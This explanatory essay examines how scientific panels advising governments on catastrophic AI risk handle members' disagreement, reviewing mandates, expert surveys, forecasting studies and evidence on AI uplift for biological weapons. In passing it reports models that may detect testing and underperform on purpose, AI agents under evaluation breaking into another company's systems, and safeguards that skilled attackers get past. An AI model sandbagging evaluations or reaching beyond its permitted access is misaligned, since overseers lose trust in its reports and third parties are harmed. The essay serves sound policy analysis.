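# How expert bodies should advise on catastrophic AI risk when their members disagree

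## Which expert bodies advise on catastrophic AI risk, and what may they say?

Expert bodies on AI are scientific panels, academy committees and advisory boards that governments or international organisations appoint to advise them. Since 2023 several have had to consider whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Some members think such a catastrophe is plausible within years, while others think the evidence for it is weak. The body must still deliver a report, often by a deadline it did not set, and governments will treat whatever the report includes or omits as a hint about whether to act.

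An expert body's mandate limits what it may write, and most mandates in this field distinguish assessments from recommendations. An assessment describes what the evidence shows and how certain it is, while a recommendation says that a named actor should do something. "Skilled attackers can get past this model's safeguards" is an assessment. "The government should make the developer fix them before release" is a recommendation, and it rests on a view about costs that the assessment does not contain.

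A hazard is something that can cause harm, and a risk is a hazard combined with the likelihood and size of the harm. Two biologists can agree that a model gives usable instructions for growing a virus, which is a hazard, and still differ a hundredfold on how likely an attack is. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm on a very large scale, for example through biological weapons or cyberattacks (organisations define "very large" differently). Precautionary advice is advice to take protective measures before anyone has established that the hazard exists.

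In its preliminary report of July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) told governments that the hazard of chemical and biological misuse by non-State actors was growing, but could not tell them how large the risk was. The panel wrote that studies show AI steadily lowering the expertise someone needs to develop and deploy bioengineered agents. It also listed this misuse among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, because the actual extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

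### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science of AI risk chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, explains why waiting for research to settle the matter is not a safe default. If governments act early, on limited evidence, their measures may turn out to be needless or wrong, but if they wait for firm evidence, they may act too late to prevent the harm. The report calls this the evidence dilemma.

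The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took up the idea in its *Preliminary Report*, citing the Safety Report. In the governance chapter, the panel says that policymakers must either decide now with insufficient scientific grounding or wait and perhaps find that they can no longer intervene. The executive summary and the panel's web page for the report emphasize the risk of waiting. This shorter version leans towards early action, since readers who learn little about the harm a mistaken measure could do have little reason to hold off.

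The evidence is late partly because the technology moves quickly, but the UN panel lists other causes that time alone will not fix. Developers hold most of the information about their own systems, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests. Many tests are now too easy to separate a very capable model from a better one, and some models may recognise when someone is testing them and lower their performance. So waiting produces evidence only if somebody builds the tests and gets access to the models in the meantime. The panel names several ways to gather evidence, including monitoring systems after release and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, and calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

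The panel also counted over 40 types of governance instrument for AI and found that they rarely include measurements of their real-world effects. A government that acts early is therefore unsure about both the danger and whether its measures will reduce it.

### The main bodies

The Safety Report originated at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024, since updated), the UK commissioned Bengio to chair the report, an interim version appeared in May 2024, and the first full report followed in January 2025. A second full report appeared in 2026.

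The UN Secretary-General convened a High-Level Advisory Body on AI in 2023. It finished its work in 2024 with a report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, that proposed a permanent scientific panel, and the General Assembly created that panel in August 2025. The EU's AI Act also provides for a scientific panel, but it works for a regulator rather than writing for governments in general. National academies are older than all of these bodies and cover many subjects besides AI.

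| Body | Who appoints it | How it adopts a text | May it recommend policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | UK commissioned the chair; the chair picks the writers; governments nominate advisers | The chair decides, after seeking consensus | No |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | No rule in the resolution; broad consensus in practice | No: "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |
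| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Its own rules of procedure, including voting | Advises the regulator and can send alerts |
| UN High-Level Advisory Body (2023–2024) | UN Secretary-General | One final report, despite differing views | Yes |
| US National Academies committees | The academies, study by study | Committee consensus, after outside review | Yes |

### Who chooses the experts

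The Safety Report keeps its writers separate from government nominees. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair chooses the writing group and senior advisers. Governments nominate an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members comment on drafts in at least two meetings per report. The panel began with nominees from the countries at the Bletchley summit and one from the UN. By July 2025, according to the UK government's list, it covered 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

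The same 40 people do all the work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually known as resolution 79/325, says that members serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General runs an open call and proposes a list, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff may not serve. The open call drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the panel's *FAQ*, and the Assembly made the appointments in February 2026.

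Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted a limited way for governments to guide the panel's administration, and more say over nominations. Richer countries refused any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, yet by Oweke's count four of the forty members hold their main job at one. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) also objects that three high-income governments and a private fund with roots in technology wealth fund a panel that warns about concentrated power.

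The EU's rules on industry ties are stricter than the UN's. Under Article 68 of the EU AI Act, *Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the European Commission selects the members, who must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and must publish a declaration of interests. The UN resolution requires candidates to disclose all their interests but does not exclude people with industry jobs. Private firms build almost all of the most advanced models, so excluding their employees leaves a panel without some of the people who know those models best. If a panel does admit them, it has to persuade outsiders that it can judge their employers fairly.

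### How a text becomes final

Disagreement does the most damage when nobody has the authority to settle it. In the Safety Report, the chair, Bengio, has that authority. He and the secretariat try to bring the government nominees to consensus. If they fail, he decides, including on the wording of the final version. The nominees then see a near-final draft, and any who still disagree may have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix. No single government's nominee can block or delete a sentence, which sets the Safety Report apart from the big environmental assessments.

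Those rules date from February 2024 and covered only the first report and its interim version. The UK government asked for a review before any later edition. In July 2025, when the second report was already in preparation, the government's notice still referred to the same document, and the only change it recorded was a new list of advisers. The second report therefore probably followed much the same procedure.

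Resolution 79/325 contains no rule on how the UN panel adopts a text. According to Oweke, this is because governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution out of expediency. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must therefore both write and administer the rules of procedure. By December 2026 the panel did not appear to have published any.

The UN panel's findings need no approval from governments or from the UN itself. By contrast, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the equivalent body for biodiversity each have a plenary of all member states that sets the procedure. Governments review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while the scientists keep responsibility for the evidence. This gives governments a stake in the result, but an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, which is too long for any AI assessment to stay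 current. Oweke also notes that approval has become more difficult as climate politics have hardened.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have let an advisory council add dissenting footnotes to the annual report and change its language by a two-thirds majority on each amendment. The resolution included neither power.

In practice the panel improvised a process, which Bengio, who also co-chairs it, explained to the General Assembly in June 2026. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), a machine-made record of the session, records him describing seven thematic working groups, weekly meetings of the whole panel, and a small editorial group, open to any member, for urgent decisions about the text. The panel first met in March and published on 1 July. It describes the result as a "broad consensus"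 that binds no member to every point.

The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that the other co-chair, the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, said the panel was deliberately cautious and included a finding only if it had broad scientific agreement. She had told the Assembly in June that forty scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and that governments should therefore treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

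That conclusion only half follows, because building toward the centre moderates the views of the least worried members as well as the most worried. A member who thinks talk of catastrophe is overblown may have accepted a stronger sentence than he would have written alone. Some members could be more worried than the text suggests and others less, and a reader cannot tell from the word "consensus" which is true of any given member.

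The EU panel can vote. *Rules of procedure* (2025), an article in the EU regulation that set up the panel, lets members adopt their internal rules by simple majority, on a proposal from the secretariat and with its agreement. Those rules must cover voting, including a silence procedure, under which a proposal normally passes unless someone objects before a deadline. Voting suits a body that may need to react quickly to a particular model, but it also allows the panel to issue an opinion over the objections of a large minority.

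### What each body may say

The Safety Report has the clearest rules. Each report must stay neutral on policy, make no recommendations about it, and state where experts agree, where they disagree, and why they disagree.

The UN panel's formula, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", is harder to apply. The panel's *FAQ* says it will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. Yet its preliminary report says "a balanced approach to AI governance" would draw on both binding law and voluntary codes and standards, and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between governments and developers. These statements favour certain policies without ordering anyone to adopt them, and The National reported that the panel's report had urged governments to cooperate more and to invest in technical expertise.

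The panel's first thematic brief took a more alarming tone but still offered assessment rather than recommendations. In July 2026 AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It adds that the panel does not predict a severe loss of human control, but does not take this uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. The release also quotes one member, the AI engineer Qinghua Lu, calling for new safeguards, which comes close to a recommendation but is attributed to her rather than to the panel. The panel issued the brief as an advance unedited version, and according to Oweke, thematic briefs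 receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

The UN panel's mandate also limits what it can say about catastrophic misuse. Resolution 79/325 confines the panel to the non-military domain, and the panel concluded that chemical and biological misuse falls outside its remit where it concerns military matters. The panel can therefore write about a terrorist group that uses AI to make a pathogen, but not about a state weapons programme that does the same with far more money and better laboratories.

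Unlike the other bodies, the EU panel can issue alerts under the Act. Article 68 charges it with alerting the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose AI, to possible systemic risks at Union level, which are roughly large-scale harms from the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 90, the panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk across the Union, and it must give its reasons. The Commission may then investigate, for example by demanding documents from the provider or evaluating the model.

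An alert is neither purely an assessment nor a recommendation. The panel only states what it suspects and why, as it would in an assessment, but the law gives an alert a practical effect that an ordinary report does not have. The threshold is also low enough to be useful to a divided panel, because members who disagree about the odds of a catastrophe might still agree that a particular model deserves a closer look. The panel also advises the AI Office on which models count as posing systemic risk, so it has a say in how the law applies to individual products, but it has no mandate to propose new law.

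Bodies that make recommendations usually have a mandate to do so. In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, his March 2026 remarks to the new scientific panel, UN Secretary-General António Guterres credited the earlier Advisory Body with "clear and concrete recommendations" despite its members' differences. He described that body's work as policy-oriented and the panel's as scientific. He singled out the recommendation to create the panel itself. This is an institutional step, which people can support even if they disagree about catastrophic risk, and is very different from a restriction on releasing models. National academies make recommendations routinely, and a consensus study from the US National Academies normally includes findings, conclusions and recommendations.

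None of these mandates appears to have changed by December 2026. The UN General Assembly may reconsider its panel's terms of reference at the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026) reports that the Assembly scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December 2026 to build support for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly UN meeting where the panel presents its work. That Dialogue takes place in New York in May 2027, and the panel's first full annual report is due in time for it.

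## What do the experts disagree about, and by how much?

AI researchers' estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe span almost the entire range from 0 to 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who considers it effectively zero. Few expert bodies will have members that far apart, but they recruit from the same professions, and surveys of those professions show that the disagreement extends well beyond a few famous names.

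### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The most detailed recent figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 specialists from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three. From a list of 24 risks, participants rated only those they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on a civilisational scale, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

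On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies take no new measures. The highest figure was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities, a category that covers AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons, break into networks or copy themselves, whether or not anyone misuses them. Weapons and cyberattacks, the category closest to catastrophic misuse, came next at 21.0%. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective measures, both figures fell to 12%, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures, so the experts may have pictured different ones.

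These averages show little about how much the experts disagree. The 95% interval around the 21.5% runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, but this shows how much the average might have shifted with a different draw of similar experts. Individual answers must have varied far more. The width of such an interval is roughly 3.9 times the standard deviation (a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average) divided by the square root of the number of people. About 120 participants claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities, which implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, or somewhat less if some of them skipped the question.

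That is larger than the average, which can only happen if the answers were lopsided, with many low ones and fewer very high ones. Suppose three quarters of the experts had answered 6% and the rest 68%. The average would be 21.5% and the interval would almost match the published one, although no expert in the group would believe anything close to 21.5%. The real answers were surely less tidy, but Saeri and colleagues report that the experts "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks without a historical record, such as dangerous capabilities and AI systems that pursue their own goals, than about risks like cybercrime, where people can base estimates on past losses.

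The published results do not show whether three rounds of reading each other's reasons brought the experts closer together on the probability of catastrophe. For questions about who is vulnerable and who is responsible, Saeri and colleagues used a strict test of consensus, requiring at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale. Of the items with a median answer of "extremely vulnerable", 81% passed, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". They did not apply this test to the probabilities of harm, and their main text gives no round-by-round figures for those probabilities. They published the raw data, so a panel could check.

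The participants were also probably more worried than AI experts in general. Saeri and colleagues tracked 826 direct and referred invitations, which produced 163 participants. The other 109 or so came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. The researchers acknowledge that volunteers may be unusually concerned, and that people who rate only their own specialism may worry about it more than outsiders do. Even in this group, priorities differed widely. When all 272 could pick their top three concerns from the full list, only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice.

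### Earlier surveys and the 2026 forecasting panel

The research project AI Impacts surveyed a much broader group, AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 (*FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad was at least 5%. DailyAI reported that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, depending on which of four versions of the question they answered. So roughly half of respondents, or a little more, put the chance below 10%, and the wording of the question changed which side had the majority.

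The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out whether discussion narrows the gap. As Hadshar describes, its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions on other subjects, for a four-stage process from June to October. Saeri and colleagues cite a tournament estimate of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century. They also note that domain experts in this kind of research often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. It is not obvious which group a panel should trust, because superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody has a track record on catastrophes.

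The institute then ran an adversarial collaboration, first published in 2024, in which concerned and sceptical forecasters worked together to find out why they disagreed. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) describes it as months of structured interaction among small groups that still produced little convergence. This weakens the case for Saeri and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial collaboration might resolve what their own method could not. The UN's scientific panel had about four months between its first meeting and its preliminary report. A panel that must also write a report in a similar time should plan for its members to still disagree at the deadline.

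Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed a standing panel of experts, called LEAP. *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts (computer scientists, people in industry, economists and think-tank researchers), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. By 2026 the experts and superforecasters were close together on at least one large question, when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning roughly AI that matches skilled people across most kinds of mental work. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100.

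*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) divides the variation in experts' forecasts into the uncertainty each expert expressed and the disagreement between experts. An expert who expects AGI in 2050 might, for example, also think that 2035 and 2080 are quite possible. Averaged over all the panel's questions, uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for about half of the variation, so about half would remain even if the experts resolved all their differences. An expert body that reports only how far apart its members are will make the subject look more certain than they think it is.

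### Why the figures do not line up

| Study | Who answered | Harm in question | By when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI-risk specialists, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or more in losses, or a comparable intangible harm | 2030 | Mean of 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2,778 published AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or a similarly severe outcome | Varies by question | Median of at least 5% |
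| Tournament described by Hadshar | 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | This century | Roughly 3% |
| Earlier tournaments cited by Saeri and colleagues | Experts and superforecasters | About 800 million deaths | 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |

The estimates in the last column differ by a factor of a thousand or more. Experts do disagree, but much of the difference comes from the questions they were asked. The Delphi study and the earlier tournaments both asked about 2030, but the death toll that defined a catastrophe was about 800 times as high in the tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth wave of the institute's current panel, which uses a threshold similar to the tournaments', 10% of the world's population. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy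 of safeguards* asks about epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, a much lower threshold.

The financial threshold in the Delphi study makes the comparison harder still. Treating $100 billion in losses as equivalent to a million deaths values a life at $100,000. Saeri and colleagues first planned to set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because estimates of the damage from some risks already exceeded that every year. One expert might therefore give weapons and cyberattacks a 20% chance of catastrophe while thinking of very expensive computer crime, and another might give the same figure while thinking of a pandemic. Saeri and colleagues admit that the levels on their scale may not match across types of harm. They also say that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but the Metaculus question they cite counts 1,000 deaths or $200 billion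 in losses. Because its threshold for deaths is much lower, the agreement supports their results less than it seems to.

The choice between a mean and a median also matters. In the imaginary group where three quarters answer 6% and the rest 68%, the mean is 21.5% and the median is 6%. The mean resembles the Delphi result and the median resembles the AI Impacts result, though both summarize the same answers. No choice of summary figure fixes this, and the formulas for combining opinions have their own problems. A panel that wants to convey its disagreement has to publish the individual answers, or at least their distribution.

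Small changes in a question can also alter what an answer means. According to comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its launch report because of an error over a "metaprediction", a question that asks panellists to predict what other people will conclude instead of what will happen. The same distinction matters for the AGI forecasts. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which is not quite an 80% chance of AGI, because AGI could arrive while panellists still disagree about what the term means.

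### What kind of disagreement is it?

Knowing that two panel members disagree widely is of limited use without knowing why. Koçak, Puranam and Truong analyzed the statements about AI risk that guests made on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, between April 2018 and March 2026. They used three language models to break each guest's argument into premises and label each premise by type. Two models worked independently, and the third compared their output and made the final decision.

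For the debate on existential risk, they paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and removed the pairs in which both came from the same person, leaving 9,182. In 82% of these pairs, the two conclusions were inconsistent. The models then searched the pairs for conflicting premises and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the two sides settled something more basic.

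| Kind of disagreement | A typical question | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Could well-behaved AI systems stop a rogue one? | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | Will AI improve slowly enough for safeguards to keep up? | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | Do current models help with bioweapons more than a search engine does? | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | How much risk are the benefits worth? | 11.1% | 16.6% |
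| Definitions | What counts as keeping an AI system under control? | About 4% | About 5.5% |

Forecasts made up about a tenth of what the guests said but a quarter of what divided them. Facts made up a larger share of what they said than of what divided them, because people tend to build their arguments on facts that nobody disputes. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but the models found seven clashes between them. Four of these depended on a single forecast, whether highly capable AI will arrive gradually enough for engineers to add safeguards along the way. The other two root disagreements were whether good AI systems could contain bad ones, and whether people's long history of finding countermeasures to new technology is any guide when the first failure might leave no chance to recover.

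I would not lean too hard on the exact percentages.

People checked only the first step, extracting the arguments. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but only after seeing the models' versions. Koçak and colleagues report no similar check of how the models classified the disagreements. In the existential-risk debate, both models identified the same clash about 74% of the time, and when they did, they gave it the same label in about 85% of cases. Causal claims and forecasts are often hard to tell apart, so the finding that together they make up about two thirds of the root disagreements is more reliable than the split between them.

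The method counts a disagreement only when both speakers address the same point, which is a more serious problem for a panel on misuse. LeCun claimed in his interview that a language model gives no meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons beyond what search engines and libraries offer. Many biosecurity specialists would dispute that, but Yampolskiy's argument did not mention such weapons, so the claim did not count as a disagreement. The podcast's existential-risk debate was also largely about losing control of AI, and only partly about people using it to attack others. Facts about current models probably divide experts on misuse more than the 19% suggests.

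Values could be undercounted too, since people often leave them unsaid. The models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises from the rest of the argument. Koçak and colleagues reply that the adversarial collaboration also traced the disagreement mainly to causal models and forecasts. This is a good reply, because its participants had months of discussion in which hidden values could come out. The study is still limited by the fact that one podcast host chose all the speakers.

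Field emailed 1,090 experts, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and the 111 who responded rated their agreement with nine statements. He concluded that they fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Respondents who thought that future AI systems would have no goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that operators can always switch off a misbehaving system.

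The evidence for two distinct camps is thin. Field linked beliefs whenever their correlation reached 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The sharpest contrasts involve safety researchers, who averaged 1.57 out of 5 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics. But every average he gives for the safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, so there were almost certainly only seven of them. Most of them came from a single fellowship programme.

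Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety research, and suggests that explaining its basic concepts better would help. That may be true, though people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about ordinary machine learning. A panel could have the two groups brief each other before it starts drafting, without assuming that the sceptics will change their minds.

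### Which disagreements could new evidence settle?

Disagreements about current facts are the easiest to resolve. If two members disagree about whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, researchers can compare novices who have the model with novices who don't. The obstacles are practical, such as cost and access to models that companies control. An expert body can at least say which test would settle the question and who could run it.

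Koçak and colleagues expect research and critical tests to narrow causal disagreements as well. Tests can do this for the early steps of a causal story, such as whether a monitoring system catches an AI agent that breaks its instructions, or whether one AI system can block an attack by another. Researchers cannot test whether the world would recover from the worst case, because the only conclusive experiment would be the catastrophe itself. Two members might therefore accept the result of every available test and still disagree about this final step. Writing out each step of the causal story helps readers see how much of the dispute can be tested.

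Most forecasts about AI capabilities will eventually be checked against results, and some already can be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to give less weight to members whose arguments depend on slow progress, although a high benchmark score doesn't mean that AI can produce a working weapon. But if an expert body waits for proof of a dangerous capability, the capability will usually exist by the time the proof arrives.

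New events do not always reduce disagreement. When the institute's panel forecast how soon governments would restrict powerful models, its members drew opposite lessons from the AI company Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. Those who expected early restrictions took it as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected late ones argued that voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of government action. They agreed on what had happened but disagreed about what causes governments to act.

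Conditional questions can separate these sources of disagreement. The institute's experts gave roughly a 25% chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid, while their median forecast without that condition was for little change. A panel could likewise ask its members how likely a catastrophic attack would be if AI reached a particular level of skill by a particular date. If their answers move close together, they mainly disagree about the pace of AI, but if not, better forecasts of capability will not do much to resolve the disagreement.

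Evidence cannot settle a disagreement over definitions, so the panel has to settle it by choosing a number of deaths, a period and a type of cause before anyone gives a probability. It can do this in an afternoon. It should ask about financial losses in a separate question.

No experiment can show how much risk is acceptable. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, and they cite American dam-safety rules. Members who agree on the 10% can still disagree about whether a standard for dams should apply to AI, because the answer depends on how they judge what people stand to gain and lose.

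Disputes about values could take up more of a panel's time than their 11% share on the podcast implies, because those guests were mostly arguing about how large the danger is. The podcast offers little direct support for this, since values made up only 6.7% of the root disagreements in its debate on jobs. The share could be quite different for individual pairs, though. Two of the four root disagreements about jobs between OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio concerned values, including whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent help for those it harms.

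Experts can disagree about the size of a risk and still agree on a response. In Field's survey, 43% of respondents said that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% said both.

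## What does the evidence on catastrophic misuse show, and why is it read differently?

Whether today's AI helps people make biological weapons is at least five questions, though it looks like a single question of fact, which a panel should be able to settle more easily than a forecast or a dispute about values. For AI to contribute to an attack, the attacker has to get hold of a capable model, and the model has to give real uplift, meaning a better chance of success than the internet and other existing tools already offer. The attacker also needs the practical skill to do the laboratory work and the intent to cause mass harm. Finally, the defences that would normally stop such a person have to fail.

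The probability of an attack by this route is the product of the probabilities of all five steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones succeed. If AI makes success at one step 1.4 times as likely and changes nothing else, the overall risk also becomes 1.4 times as large. That increase matters far more if an attack was already plausible than if it was nearly impossible. Researchers have measured some of these steps and hardly studied others, so two experts can accept every published result and still disagree widely about the overall risk.

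### Access and written tests

Access is the least disputed step, since anyone can pay to use most leading models. The open question is how well their safeguards hold. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes vulnerabilities in every system tested. But safeguards vary a lot. For some kinds of harmful request, the effort experts needed to get past them differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

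An attacker can also avoid a company's safeguards by downloading an open model and running it privately. AISI cites outside estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, so the safeguards on a new commercial model may delay such an attacker by less than a year.

Models now score well above specialists on written biology tests. The developer of the Beam model tested 13 models on 100 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting with human pathogens (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The models scored between 48.3% and 61%, compared with 31% for human experts. The developer cautions that a related virology test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

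These results have weakened one of the main arguments developers had for calling a model safe. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that companies could once use scores below expert level to help rule out serious risk. These scores helped show that a model had not reached a danger threshold, the level of capability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger protections. A high score does not show that a model has reached that threshold, so developers now need other evidence.

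Some of that evidence comes from experiments that compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews them. Two early studies, by OpenAI and by RAND, a US research organisation, found no clear benefit from AI. Later ones found a large benefit for work done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI outperformed experts.

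| Study | What participants did | AI group compared with internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with GPT-4 | Answered questions about creating a biological threat | At most a mild gain, not statistically significant |
| RAND | Planned an attack on paper | No significant difference in how viable the plans were |
| AISI | Wrote a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol |
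| Zhang and colleagues | Eight sets of computer-based biology tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |

The two large figures are on different scales. The 4.7 is a ratio of odds, so success was less than 4.7 times as common with AI. If 20% of AISI's internet group had written a feasible protocol, for example, the figure would imply that 54% of the AI group did, which is 2.7 times the share. That is still a large effect, and it shows that AI can help a beginner produce a good plan.

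Specialised AI tools that learn from biological data and help scientists design molecules matter here, as well as chatbots. A committee of the US National Academies studied these tools in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). They depend on experimental data. The protein-structure model AlphaFold, for instance, learned from about 200,000 known structures. A summary figure in the report describes current tools as limited in their ability to model and predict how a pathogen causes disease. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a commentary on the report, explains that the committee favoured measures that would take effect only if particular capabilities emerged over blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks.

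The committee's finding is reassuring only about the design of new pathogens, and a novice would more likely try to copy a known one. The limit it found on AI's ability to design pathogens may also be shifting. *AI让生物武器更易研发*, an article on AI and biological weapons in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, reports that researchers have used generative AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria. But the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that a computer-generated design remains a prediction until someone makes and tests it.

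### The trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on practical skill, a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a laboratory. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which of the supplied materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

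The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

Other results favoured AI slightly. More of the AI group succeeded at growing and maintaining cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps and found the AI group ahead at 21 of them. But people who used AI more heavily did no better on the cell task than those who used it less, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

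Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The 95% interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, ranges from a moderate hindrance to a substantial benefit. They had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

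#### What the trial could detect

The team had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group. With the low rates it got, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds, which would have meant about 12% of the AI group finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

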